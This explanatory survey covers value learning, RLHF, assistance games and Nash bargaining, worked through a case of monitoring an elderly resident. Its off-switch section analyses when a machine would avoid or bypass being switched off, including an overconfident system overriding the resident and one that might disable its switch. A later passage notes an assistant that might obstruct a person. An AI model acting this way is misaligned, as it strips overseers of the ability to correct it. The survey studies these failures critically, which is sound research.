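# Bargaining and Feedback Control as Ways for AI Systems to Learn and Reconcile Values

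## What value learning is, and what games and feedback add to it

Value learning is the attempt to have AI systems infer what people value from their choices, words, corrections or ratings, and then act on what they infer. It is a branch of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave in accordance with human values. Designers use it because goals are hard to write down. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game in which the score was a poor measure of racing well. An agent trained to maximize the score went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

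In most work on value learning, researchers infer a single reward function from what people do or say they prefer, then train a system to maximize it. Two older fields, game theory and control theory, can add to this approach. Game theory is the study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties do. Some researchers use it to model learning as an interaction between person and machine, or to model a conflict of values as a bargaining problem. Control theory is the study of how to keep a changing system near an intended condition by repeatedly measuring and correcting it. Applied to values, it suggests keeping them within bounds rather than maximizing them.

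### Values, preferences and rewards

A value is something that a person or group considers important, such as safety or independence. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar definition, "human abstract concepts that guide behaviour", and formalizes it. For each value, a function scores every alternative by how well it accords with that value. A person's value system then ranks the alternatives by combining these scores according to how important each value is to that person.

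A preference only ranks one option above another. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) stress in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that it does not show why one option is better. A traveller who takes the train instead of a plane may care about emissions or be afraid of flying, and someone who knows only her preference cannot tell whether a cleaner aircraft would change her mind.

A utility function is a numerical scale that represents how strongly a party prefers each outcome. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern justified its use by proving that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if maximizing the expected value of such a function. One condition is that the person can rank any two options. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, so doubling every number in a utility function does not change the preferences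 it represents.

Reward is the corresponding notion in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. It is a number given for a single step or answer, and the system learns to collect as much of it as possible. The system learns a policy, a rule that specifies what to do in each situation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates these terms with a thermostat that learns when to heat a room. The situation is the current room temperature, and the possible actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise, and one sensible policy is to turn the heater on below 70°F. Lambert also warns that "value" has two meanings. In reinforcement learning it means an estimate of future reward, while in discussions of alignment it means a moral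 or ethical principle, and it is not always clear which meaning a paper uses. The second meaning is the relevant one here.

A principal is a person or group on whose behalf an AI system acts. Gabriel distinguishes six things that could determine what the system should do: the principal's instructions, intentions, preferences revealed in behaviour, the preferences the principal would have if rational and informed, interests, and values. These can conflict. King Midas got what he asked for but not what he intended, and an addict's behaviour reveals a preference that is against the addict's interest.

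### The recipe: infer one reward, then maximize it

The older form of value learning is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner watches someone act and searches for the reward function that would make the observed behaviour a good choice. Since people make mistakes, the usual model allows for noise by setting the probability of a choice c proportional to exp(β·E[U(c)]), where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the choice and β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the option with the highest expected utility.

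The form that shaped today's chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works from comparisons. Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect human judgements about which of two answers is better, and fit a reward model to those judgements. Finally they adjust the language model so that its answers earn high reward, usually with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. The link between judgements and rewards is a short formula, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) states as

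P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

This is the noisy-choice model again, with two options and β = 1. If 73 per cent of raters prefer the first answer, its fitted reward is higher by about 1, and if raters split evenly, the rewards are equal. For InstructGPT, whose methods ChatGPT inherited, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final step. Laboratories have since added many stages, including training on problems whose answers a program can check, but RLHF is still the main method for training on human preferences.

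Inferring rewards from behaviour is difficult because several different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) traces this problem back to the first algorithms of this kind. For example, if the reward is zero for everything, every action is optimal, so no observation can rule that reward function out. To narrow the possibilities, the learner has to make assumptions about how people choose, and Gabriel notes that these tend to be controversial.

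Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They found that 79 per cent did not define values, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87 per cent relied on maximizing utility in some form. The sample favours this result because it was built from papers citing four landmark works on training on human preferences, but the figures are still informative about that line of research.

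### One person, one scale, fixed values

The recipe treats its data as if they came from one person whose values fit on one scale and stay fixed. All three assumptions can be harmless in a narrow task. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that people buying groceries or planning a trip usually know how to weigh quality against cost. Outside such settings, each assumption fails in a different way.

A reward model pools the judgements of many raters. Suppose 60 per cent prefer one style of answer and 40 per cent another. The formula yields a reward gap of about 0.4, the same as for one person who chooses the first style 60 per cent of the time, and maximizing the reward then pushes the system towards that style for everybody. Two equal camps with strongly opposed preferences yield a gap of zero, as would universal indifference. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From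 AI?*, found such disagreement in what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49 per cent of the answers, and no other value came up in as many as a quarter. Those who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it: some wanted sources, some expert opinion, and some unpopular views. The percentages are rough, since the answers averaged 40 words and people may hold values they did not mention. Direct conflicts are better evidence of disagreement, such as when some respondents asked for safety restrictions and others rejected them.

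Using one scale is a problem even for a single person's values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security and no political freedom. She may find neither option better and yet not regard them as equal. A scalar reward cannot represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. It therefore leaves no room for incommensurability, the absence of a common scale for two values. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a partial fix, a reward with a separate component for each value and a different set of weights for each cluster of like-minded people. This keeps the values visible, but within each cluster the weights still add them up into one number.

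People's values also change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that even the work that carefully modelled human error assumed that a person's way of choosing stays the same over time. But people learn, reconsider and adapt to their circumstances. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have known little but hardship may reconcile themselves to deprivation, so a system that relies on their preferences will infer that they want little. Lambert notes that people's preferences can shift even while they label a long series of examples. The AI system itself may cause some of the change. In Smart and colleagues' sample, 53 per cent of papers treated values as static, but this figure deserves little weight because pairs of raters agreed on that item only 51 per cent of the time.

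### What game theory adds

In game theory, a game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff for every player under every combination of strategies. For example, the players might be two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road, each of whom can keep left or keep right. Both get a good payoff if they make the same choice and a terrible one if they don't. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by switching alone. This game has two equilibria, one where both drivers keep left and one where both keep right, and different countries have settled on different ones.

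An equilibrium need not be good for anybody. At a concert where the whole audience stands, no one can see better by sitting down, but if everyone sat, they would all have the same view in more comfort. The standing audience is in equilibrium, but the outcome is not Pareto-efficient. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if improving it for one party would make it worse for another.

Both of these are non-cooperative games, in which each player chooses separately and nothing enforces a promise. Cooperative game theory instead assumes that the parties can make binding agreements, and studies which agreement they should or would make. For example, two friends who want to rent a flat with one large and one small bedroom can sign a contract about who gets which room and at what rent. The result will depend partly on what each can fall back on if the talks fail, called the disagreement point. A bargaining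 solution is a rule that picks one of the feasible agreements, given that point. AI researchers also use "cooperative" in a different sense, for games in which all players share the same payoff, like two people carrying a sofa downstairs.

Games are attractive for value learning because they give each party its own utility function. This preserves disagreements between the parties, which the standard approach would treat as noise. A game can also model a person who knows that a machine is learning from her and chooses her actions to teach or mislead it.

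### What control theory adds

Someone adjusting a shower is doing feedback control. The water temperature is the state, the condition of the system at a given moment. The temperature she wants, say 38°C, is the set point. She is the controller, the part that decides on corrections. Feedback means that she feels the water, compares its temperature with the set point and turns the tap accordingly.

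A system is stable if it returns to its intended state after a disturbance, for instance when somebody runs a kitchen tap while someone else is in the shower. Stability depends on the size of the corrections. Suppose the shower is 4 degrees too cold. If each adjustment removes half the error, the error shrinks to 2 degrees, then 1, then a half. If each adjustment instead changes the temperature by 2.25 times the error, the water goes from 4 degrees too cold to 5 too hot, then to more than 6 too cold, and the swings keep growing even if the bather has good intentions and an accurate thermometer. In general, if each correction is k times the error, the new error is (1 − k) times the old one, and it dies away only when k lies between 0 and 2.

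Overshooting a set point is an error, just as falling short is, which distinguishes it from a quantity to maximize. The difference lies in how designers state the goal, since a reward can also express a target, as Lambert's thermostat shows. Repeated measurement is the more important contribution. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 articles and concluded that alignment is best defined as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents. A feedback loop matches that definition better than a reward function fitted once. But the loop cannot determine whether 38 degrees is the right temperature, so the set point has to come from outside it.

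### A worked case: monitoring an elderly resident

A simple invented case combines the two approaches. A care system chooses a monitoring level m between 0 and 1 for an elderly resident who lives alone. At m = 0 nobody monitors her, and at m = 1 sensors monitor her around the clock. The resident values independence and has utility 1 − m, while her daughter values safety and has utility √m.

| Monitoring level m | Resident, 1 − m | Daughter, √m |
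|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

Because the daughter's utility grows with the square root of m, the first sensors help her most, and a quarter of full monitoring gives her half of her maximum utility. Each equal increase in m lowers the resident's utility by the same amount. Raising m always helps the daughter and hurts the resident, so every level from 0 to 1 is Pareto-efficient, and efficiency alone cannot determine which level to choose.

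The single-reward recipe does badly here. The two women vote in opposite directions when asked to compare no monitoring with full monitoring, so the fitted model gives both options the same reward. A designer might instead maximize the sum of the two utilities, 1 − m + √m, which gives m = 1/4. But this result depends on the units of each utility scale, which are arbitrary. Writing the daughter's utility as 2√m leaves her preferences unchanged but moves the maximum to m = 1, which takes the resident from light monitoring to constant surveillance.

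This raises two questions. The first is how to settle a conflict of values like the one between mother and daughter, and what makes one settlement better than another. The second is how to maintain a settlement when the mother may have a fall, the daughter may move closer, and either may feel differently about the sensors after a year with them.

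## Learning one person's values as a cooperative game

In the monitoring example, the resident knows how much her privacy matters to her, but the care system doesn't. An assistance game models this gap as a cooperative game in which a person and a machine share one payoff that only the person knows. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) to fix two flaws in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. One is that a robot that copies the reward function of someone making her morning coffee will try to get coffee for itself. The assistance game avoids this by giving the machine the fixed goal of maximizing the person's reward and letting it learn what that reward is.

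The other flaw is harder to fix. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act efficiently, as if nobody were watching. Making a cup of coffee quickly is a poor way to teach somebody to do it. A good teacher explains the steps and points out where the spare coffee is, and a good pupil asks what the buttons do. Inverse reinforcement learning leaves out both the explaining and the asking, because it assumes that one side performs and the other only observes.

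### The formal game

An assistance game has these parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ, the actions open to the person and to the machine
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the reward, which depends on a parameter θ from a set Θ
- P₀(s₀, θ), a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know
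- γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less

The game starts with a randomly drawn state and θ, and only the person sees θ. At every step, both players see the state, each chooses an action, and both receive the same reward R. The machine cannot observe this reward directly. It starts with a prior probability distribution over θ and revises it as it watches what the person does. The best pair of policies maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards.

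In the care example, θ could be the weight the resident gives to privacy relative to safety. Her actions might include covering a sensor, and the system's might include switching one off or asking her about it. The game has a single principal whose θ stays fixed, so it leaves out her daughter and any change in the resident's own values.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, because θ is the only thing the players do not both know, some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the machine's probabilities for θ. The two-player game can therefore be solved as a planning problem for one decision-maker with incomplete information. Such problems are still difficult, and the solution assumes that the players can coordinate their policies perfectly beforehand, which a person and a newly bought robot cannot do.

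### Why the person teaches and the machine asks

The person and the machine share a payoff, which is higher when the machine knows what the person wants. This gives the person a reason to teach and the machine a reason to learn, even though the game doesn't reward either activity directly.

In an example from the same paper, a person and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose the robot's prior over θ is uniform. With no further information, it does best to make 50 of each, for a payoff of 50. If it could learn θ exactly, its expected payoff would rise to about 68, so asking her for θ is worthwhile unless doing so reduces the payoff by more than the difference.

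Suppose a person slightly prefers paperclips, with θ = 0.52. If she acts as though she were alone, she makes two paperclips. A robot that expects such behaviour infers only that θ is above 0.5, estimates it at 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips. The total payoff is 92 × 0.52, or about 47.8. If she instead makes one of each item, she loses 0.04 on her own items, but the robot infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, which raises the total to 51. Expert demonstrations are therefore not always the best lessons, since she does better by acting against her slight preference to teach the robot. Averaged over all values of θ, teaching adds only about 0.4 per cent to the payoff in this example, but the benefit will vary from task to task.

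### The off-switch game

The same reasoning leads a machine to defer to a person. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks when a machine would leave its off switch alone. In the game, the machine can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

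Suppose the care system is considering a camera in the resident's bedroom. She would either welcome it, which is worth +10 to her, or hate it, which is worth −6, and the system considers these equally likely. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats this uncertainty as a move by Nature: chance settles the value before play begins, and only the person knows the result. The system's options compare as follows:

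- Acting at once yields ½ × 10 + ½ × (−6) = 2.
- Switching itself off yields 0.
- Waiting yields ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, if she never errs, because she allows the camera only when she wants it.

Waiting is best because her answer gives the machine information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person always chooses what is better for her, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the machine is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The proof parallels a standard result in decision theory, that free information never lowers expected utility.

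The result depends on a link between what she wants and what she does. If she errs with probability e, a good camera gets through with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Waiting then yields

½ × 10(1 − e) + ½ × (−6)e = 5 − 8e.

Waiting yields more than acting at once, which yields 2, only while e is below 0.375. At e = 0.5 her answer is a coin toss, so the machine has no reason to defer to her, and waiting yields only 1.

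### When the reason to defer disappears

One objection is that the machine defers less as it learns. Let p be the probability it assigns to the camera being welcome. Waiting helps when she stops a bad action and hurts when she stops a good one, so the advantage of waiting over acting at once is 6(1 − p)(1 − e) − 10pe. The last column of the table gives the error rate e at which this advantage is zero.

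| Probability p that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting, if she never errs | Error rate above which acting wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 0.375 |
| 0.8 | 6.8 | 8 | 0.130 |
| 0.9 | 8.4 | 9 | 0.063 |
| 0.99 | 9.84 | 9.9 | 0.006 |

A machine that is 99% certain (p = 0.99) will not defer to a person who errs once in a hundred decisions. A completely certain machine will defer only to someone who never errs.

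Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reply that this is sometimes right. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler is a bad judge of it. The reply works only if the machine's certainty is justified, because the machine compares acting with waiting using its own probabilities. Suppose it assigns 0.99 to the camera being welcome when the evidence supports only 0.5, and the resident errs 5 per cent of the time. By its own calculation, acting yields 9.84 and waiting 9.40, so it installs the camera. With the correct probabilities, acting yields 2 and waiting 4.6, so the machine's overconfidence leads it to bypass the off switch when the resident needs it.

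A wrong model of human error can do the same damage. If the machine has the right prior but puts her error rate at 40 per cent instead of 5, it values waiting at 1.8 and acting at 2, so it acts. Overrating her does less harm in this example. If she errs 45 per cent of the time and the machine assumes she never does, it waits and gets 1.4 instead of 2.

Designers might respond by making the machine less certain than its evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty strengthened the machine's incentive to wait, but the machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. The loss from adding more uncertainty was steeper when the machine had more actions to choose from. They concluded that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. Their advice to represent uncertainty accurately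 is sound, but it restates the problem of the wrong prior without solving it.

They also acknowledged that the person's decision is the only source of information in their game. With other sources, a machine might disable the switch, investigate for itself, and then decide.

### Reading actions as lessons

Interpreting the person better can make up for some wrong priors. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, study a robot that helps someone build one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are in place, the person adds the third, and the robot adds the last. Shape A requires her to put the third block at the side. Shape B needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order.

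Suppose she wants A and puts her block at the side. A robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes she would certainly do this if she wanted A, and would have a 50 per cent chance of doing it if she wanted B. If its prior probability for A was b, its updated probability for A is 2b/(1 + b). A prior of 0.25 rises only to 0.4, so the robot still thinks B more likely and completes B. A block on top would only strengthen its belief in B. She cannot stop the robot from building the wrong shape whenever its prior for that shape exceeds two thirds, however rational it assumes her to be.

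A robot that reads her move as a deliberate lesson instead concludes that she wants A if she puts the block at the side, even if A seemed unlikely beforehand. If she wanted B, she would have put the block on top, because that leaves no doubt. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that interpreting moves this way is part of an optimal solution for a class of games in which both players can independently work out an unambiguous match between goals and actions.

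Critics of this approach had argued that it relies too heavily on the person intending to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that it makes the robot more responsive to her whether or not she intends to teach. But that responsiveness can also cause errors. A person who wants B but puts her block at the side without thinking about what that signals may get A. The method also cannot recover a goal that the robot's prior excludes.

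### AssistanceZero and the problem of scale

For years researchers solved assistance games only in toy settings with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) used a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Only the person sees a blueprint of the house, so the assistant has to infer the house from what the person builds. Both place and break blocks on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and a correct block earns +1 and an incorrect one −1.

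The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns directly from reward. The assistant learned to build almost nothing, because its own blocks were often wrong early in training and the shared reward also fluctuated with the person's actions. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers warned that this incentive might lead it to obstruct the person in order to do the work itself.

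Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each cell and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess, then simulates possible continuations and picks an action. The researchers tested both algorithms on unseen houses with a simulated person trained to imitate real players:

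| Assistant | Share of house completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the simulated person and found that the choice affected how well the assistants performed, which bears on the objection about wrong models of human error. Models that assumed people maximize reward, with or without some noise, predicted real players badly and produced the worst assistants. The best assistants came from models that combined imitation of real players with planning. Recordings of only five people, 18 building sessions in all, were enough to train these models.

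In the final test, 16 participants each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with a human expert, and with an assistant trained to imitate the expert, in varying order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

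This is good evidence that assistance games can work beyond toy problems, but weaker evidence that they beat current methods of training chatbots. The imitator corresponds only to the first stage of RLHF, and Laidlaw and colleagues left out a full RLHF baseline because raters could hardly judge a single action, such as a step to the left, in isolation. The task also avoids the hardest part of value learning. The blueprint specifies the goal exactly, and the assistant had a good prior because the training and test houses came from the same collection. The researchers outline how to train a language model this way, with chat messages as actions and a second model evaluating whether the task succeeded, but they did not try it.

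In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a person and an assistant who interact over many rounds, where the assistant sees only the person's actions. They give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for this setting. In the long run, these algorithms secure at least about 63 per cent of the reward that the best pair of policies would have earned in hindsight. They also prove that guaranteeing a higher fraction is computationally intractable. This is a worst-case result, so an assistant may still do much better on a task with as much structure as house-building.

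### One person served by several imperfect systems

An assistance game assumes that the machine and the person have the same payoff. Companies that sell AI systems also have other interests. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether someone can get the benefits of an aligned system by consulting several misaligned ones.

In their model, a user must choose an action, and the best choice depends on facts she cannot observe. Several AI providers have relevant information, and each has its own utility function over her action and the facts. Each provider commits to a rule for how its system will converse, much as a company fixes a model's weights before release. The user sees these rules, talks to the systems, updates her beliefs, and picks the action with the highest expected utility for her. The providers choose their rules knowing she will respond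 this way. The question is how well she does when their rules are in equilibrium.

The main condition concerns the providers' utilities taken together. There must be non-negative weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action a and every state of the facts y

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε,

where Uᵢ is the utility of provider i, u is the user's, and ε is the allowed error. In other words, some weighted average of the providers' utilities must come close to hers, even if no single one does. The user need not know the weights.

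Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor consulting medical AI systems, each sponsored by a drug company. Every system favours effective treatment but gets a bonus when the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. If each drug has one maker and all the makers take part, averaging spreads the bonuses equally over the drugs and recovers the doctor's own ranking of them. Averaging does not remove a bias that all the systems share. For example, with two companies and a bonus of 0.2, the average overrates both drugs by 0.1 compared with prescribing nothing, and the smallest possible ε is 0.05.

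Under this condition, the user's expected utility in every equilibrium is at least V − 2ε, where V is what she would get from one perfectly aligned provider. Suppose a provider switched to the rule that a perfectly aligned one would use. The user could then get at least V. Because no provider can gain by switching in equilibrium, each one does at least as well there as it would after the switch. The weighted average of their utilities is therefore also at least as high in equilibrium. That average is within ε of the user's utility for both outcomes, so her equilibrium utility can fall below V by at most 2ε.

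This argument requires the switch to have the same outcome whichever provider makes it, which holds if an aligned provider could lead the user to her best action. Two variants relax this requirement. In one, the user reports her beliefs honestly and chooses with some noise, and the guarantee has further error terms. In the other, she evaluates all the systems and uses only the best one, and the bound of 2ε holds with no further assumption about the information.

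To test the condition, Collina and colleagues had a language model score 1,000 ethical scenarios, using one prompt to represent the user and 100 rewordings of it to represent the providers. The best weighted average had about 52 per cent less squared error than the best single provider. The reduction was over 70 per cent for film ratings, where the user's utilities were average ratings by real people. An unweighted average did worse on the films than the best single provider, so the weights matter. Combinations of nine language models also matched individual Americans' answers to opinion polls better than any single model did. These results support the idea behind the condition more than the condition itself, because they measure average error, while the theorem requires a bound that holds for every action and state.

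The researchers also computed equilibria for small games with up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and usually better. In most cases, adding just a second provider brought a significant gain.

Real markets may not behave like this. Collina and colleagues note that equilibria of such games are hard to compute even in simpler settings, and that they assume a user who draws correct conclusions from everything she hears. The result also requires competition, since they show that the condition on utilities does not secure the best outcome when providers ignore one another. An equilibrium only rules out gains from one provider switching alone, so the guarantee does not cover providers that collude. The model has one user, or many with identical utilities, and they leave users who want different things to later work.

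## Bargaining solutions and the power behind them

The resident and her daughter want different things, so they have no shared payoff for an assistance game to maximize. Game theorists describe such a conflict as a bargaining problem. It consists of a set of feasible utility pairs, one for each possible agreement, and a disagreement point, the pair the parties get if they don't agree. The parties may also agree to choose between two options at random, so any mixture of two feasible pairs is feasible too. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave the problem this form and derived a single solution from a few general conditions.

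Suppose that if the two women cannot agree, the resident will have to move into a care home. She gives the home a utility of 0.2, the same as living in her flat with monitoring at m = 0.8. Her daughter gives it 0.3, the same as m = 0.09. Both women prefer any monitoring level between 0.09 and 0.8 to the home, and a bargaining solution has to pick one level in that range.

### Nash's axioms and the product rule

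Nash's solution rests on four axioms:

- Pareto efficiency: the parties do not settle for an agreement if another one would be better for both.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties gain the same amount. Nash explains this as equal bargaining skill.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of someone's utility scale does not change the agreement. Nash does not number this among his assumptions, because it follows from his definition of utility.
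- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the parties would choose an agreement from a large set, they also choose it from any smaller set that contains it.

Only one rule satisfies all four. It picks the agreement that maximizes the product of the two gains,

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the parties' utilities under the agreement and d₁ and d₂ are their disagreement utilities.

In the proof, we measure each party's utility from the disagreement point and choose the units so that the agreement with the largest product of utilities becomes (1, 1), as scale invariance permits. No feasible pair can then add up to more than 2, because some mixture of that pair with (1, 1) would have a product above 1. We can therefore enclose the feasible set in a large square that is symmetric between the parties and has one side on the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. In the square, the only efficient and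 symmetric choice is (1, 1). The original set lies inside the square and contains (1, 1), so the parties must choose (1, 1) from the original set too.

In Nash's example, two people, Bill and Jack, barter without money. Under the product rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so handing it over lowers the sum of their gains. But if Bill kept it, he would gain 14 and Jack 4, and the product would fall to 56. Giving up the ball reduces Bill's gain by 14 per cent and raises Jack's by 25 per cent. Under the product rule, a small change is an improvement whenever one party's gain rises by a larger percentage than the other's falls.

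### Three other rules

Nash's rule can leave someone worse off when their options improve. Suppose two business partners can reach gains of (0, 100), (75, 75), (100, 0) or any mixture of these. Nash's rule gives each of them 75. A new opportunity then makes (100, 70) possible too. Whatever the first partner gets, the second can now have at least as much as before, and usually more. Yet Nash's rule now selects (100, 70), so the second partner loses 5.

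Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with a monotonicity axiom that forbids such losses. Their rule gives both parties the same fraction of the largest gain each could get without pushing the other below the disagreement point. It raises both business partners from 75 to about 77 when the new opportunity appears.

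The drawback is that options nobody would choose can affect the result. In the care example, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives m = 0.40. If a regulator banned all monitoring above m = 0.5, the daughter's largest possible gain would shrink, and the rule would give m = 0.33. Nash's rule would give 0.39 with or without the ban.

The equal-gains rule, which Kalai introduced in 1977, gives both parties the same increase in utility. It satisfies monotonicity and all of Nash's axioms except scale invariance. The utilitarian rule, which maximizes the sum of the utilities, also violates scale invariance. It ignores the disagreement point too, unless designers require that nobody end up below it.

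In the care example, Nash's level is the m that maximizes (0.8 − m)(√m − 0.3). This requires 3m − 0.6√m − 0.8 = 0, which gives √m ≈ 0.626 and m ≈ 0.39. The resident's largest possible gain is 0.71, at m = 0.09, and the daughter's is 0.59, at m = 0.8. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule sets m ≈ 0.40, where each gets 56 per cent of her largest possible gain.

| Rule | Nash axiom it gives up | m | Resident's gain | Daughter's gain | m if the daughter's scale doubles |
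|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Scale invariance | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Nash | None | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Equal gains | Scale invariance | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

### Should the unit of utility matter?

The last column doubles the daughter's whole scale, including her disagreement utility. As in the first section, the utilitarian rule moves to constant surveillance, which the resident likes even less than the care home. Even if nobody were allowed to end up below the disagreement point, the rule would give m = 0.8. The equal-gains rule moves to less monitoring, because the daughter now needs less of it to reach the same gain on her scale. Nash's product doubles at every level of m, so its maximum stays at the same m.

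Supporters of Nash's rule count this in its favour, because a settlement that depends on an arbitrary unit is arbitrary. Learned rewards make the problem worse, because the noisy-choice model from the first section infers larger differences in reward from people who answer more consistently. If a system fitted one reward model to each woman and added the results, the more consistent woman's preferences would count for more, whether or not she cared more.

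Critics reply that a larger utility scale could represent a real difference in how strongly people feel. One daughter may be mildly uneasy about her mother while another lies awake every night, yet both may rank every option and every gamble the same way. Nash's rule gives them the same settlement. It can also favour people who need less. Suppose a rich and a poor person can split £100 if they agree on how, and get nothing otherwise. The rich person's utility is the amount received, so every pound is worth the same to them. The poor person's utility is the square root of the amount, so the first few pounds matter most. Nash's rule gives the poor person only about £33. This will seem perverse to anyone who thinks people's needs can be compared, though sceptics will ask what common unit the comparison uses.

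### How haggling leads to Nash's solution

Nash's axioms describe an agreement but not how the parties reach it. Economists have tried to model that process with games in which the parties take turns making offers. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) studied two versions, one where the parties are impatient and so value an agreement less the later it comes, and one where the talks may break down.

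Suppose that in the second version, each refusal carries a probability q that the talks collapse and the resident goes to the home. In equilibrium, each woman proposes a level that the other is barely willing to accept rather than refuse and make her own proposal. If q is 10 per cent, the resident proposes m = 0.37 and the daughter 0.41. If q is 1 per cent, they propose 0.390 and 0.394.

The resident offers her daughter exactly (1 − q) times the gain that the daughter's own proposal would give her, and the daughter does the same in return. Both proposals therefore have the same product of gains. They lie on either side of the level with the largest product, which is Nash's solution, and approach it as q shrinks.

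Binmore and colleagues add that the result holds only with the proper disagreement point, which here is what happens if the talks collapse. The result also requires that the parties can't do much to each other while they negotiate. In Busch and Wen's *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (1995), the parties play a game that determines their payoffs in each period without agreement. For example, the daughter might stop visiting until her mother gives in. Busch and Wen show that such a model can have several equilibria, so haggling no longer leads to a single predicted settlement.

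### Learning to compute Nash's solution

Nash's solution is easy to calculate when the utilities are simple formulas. But in real negotiations, the full set of feasible agreements may be unknown, and AI systems trained on records of human bargaining tend to copy people's mistakes. In *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026) trained a model to approximate Nash's solution. Given each party's disagreement utility, budget and priorities, the model produces a pair of utilities.

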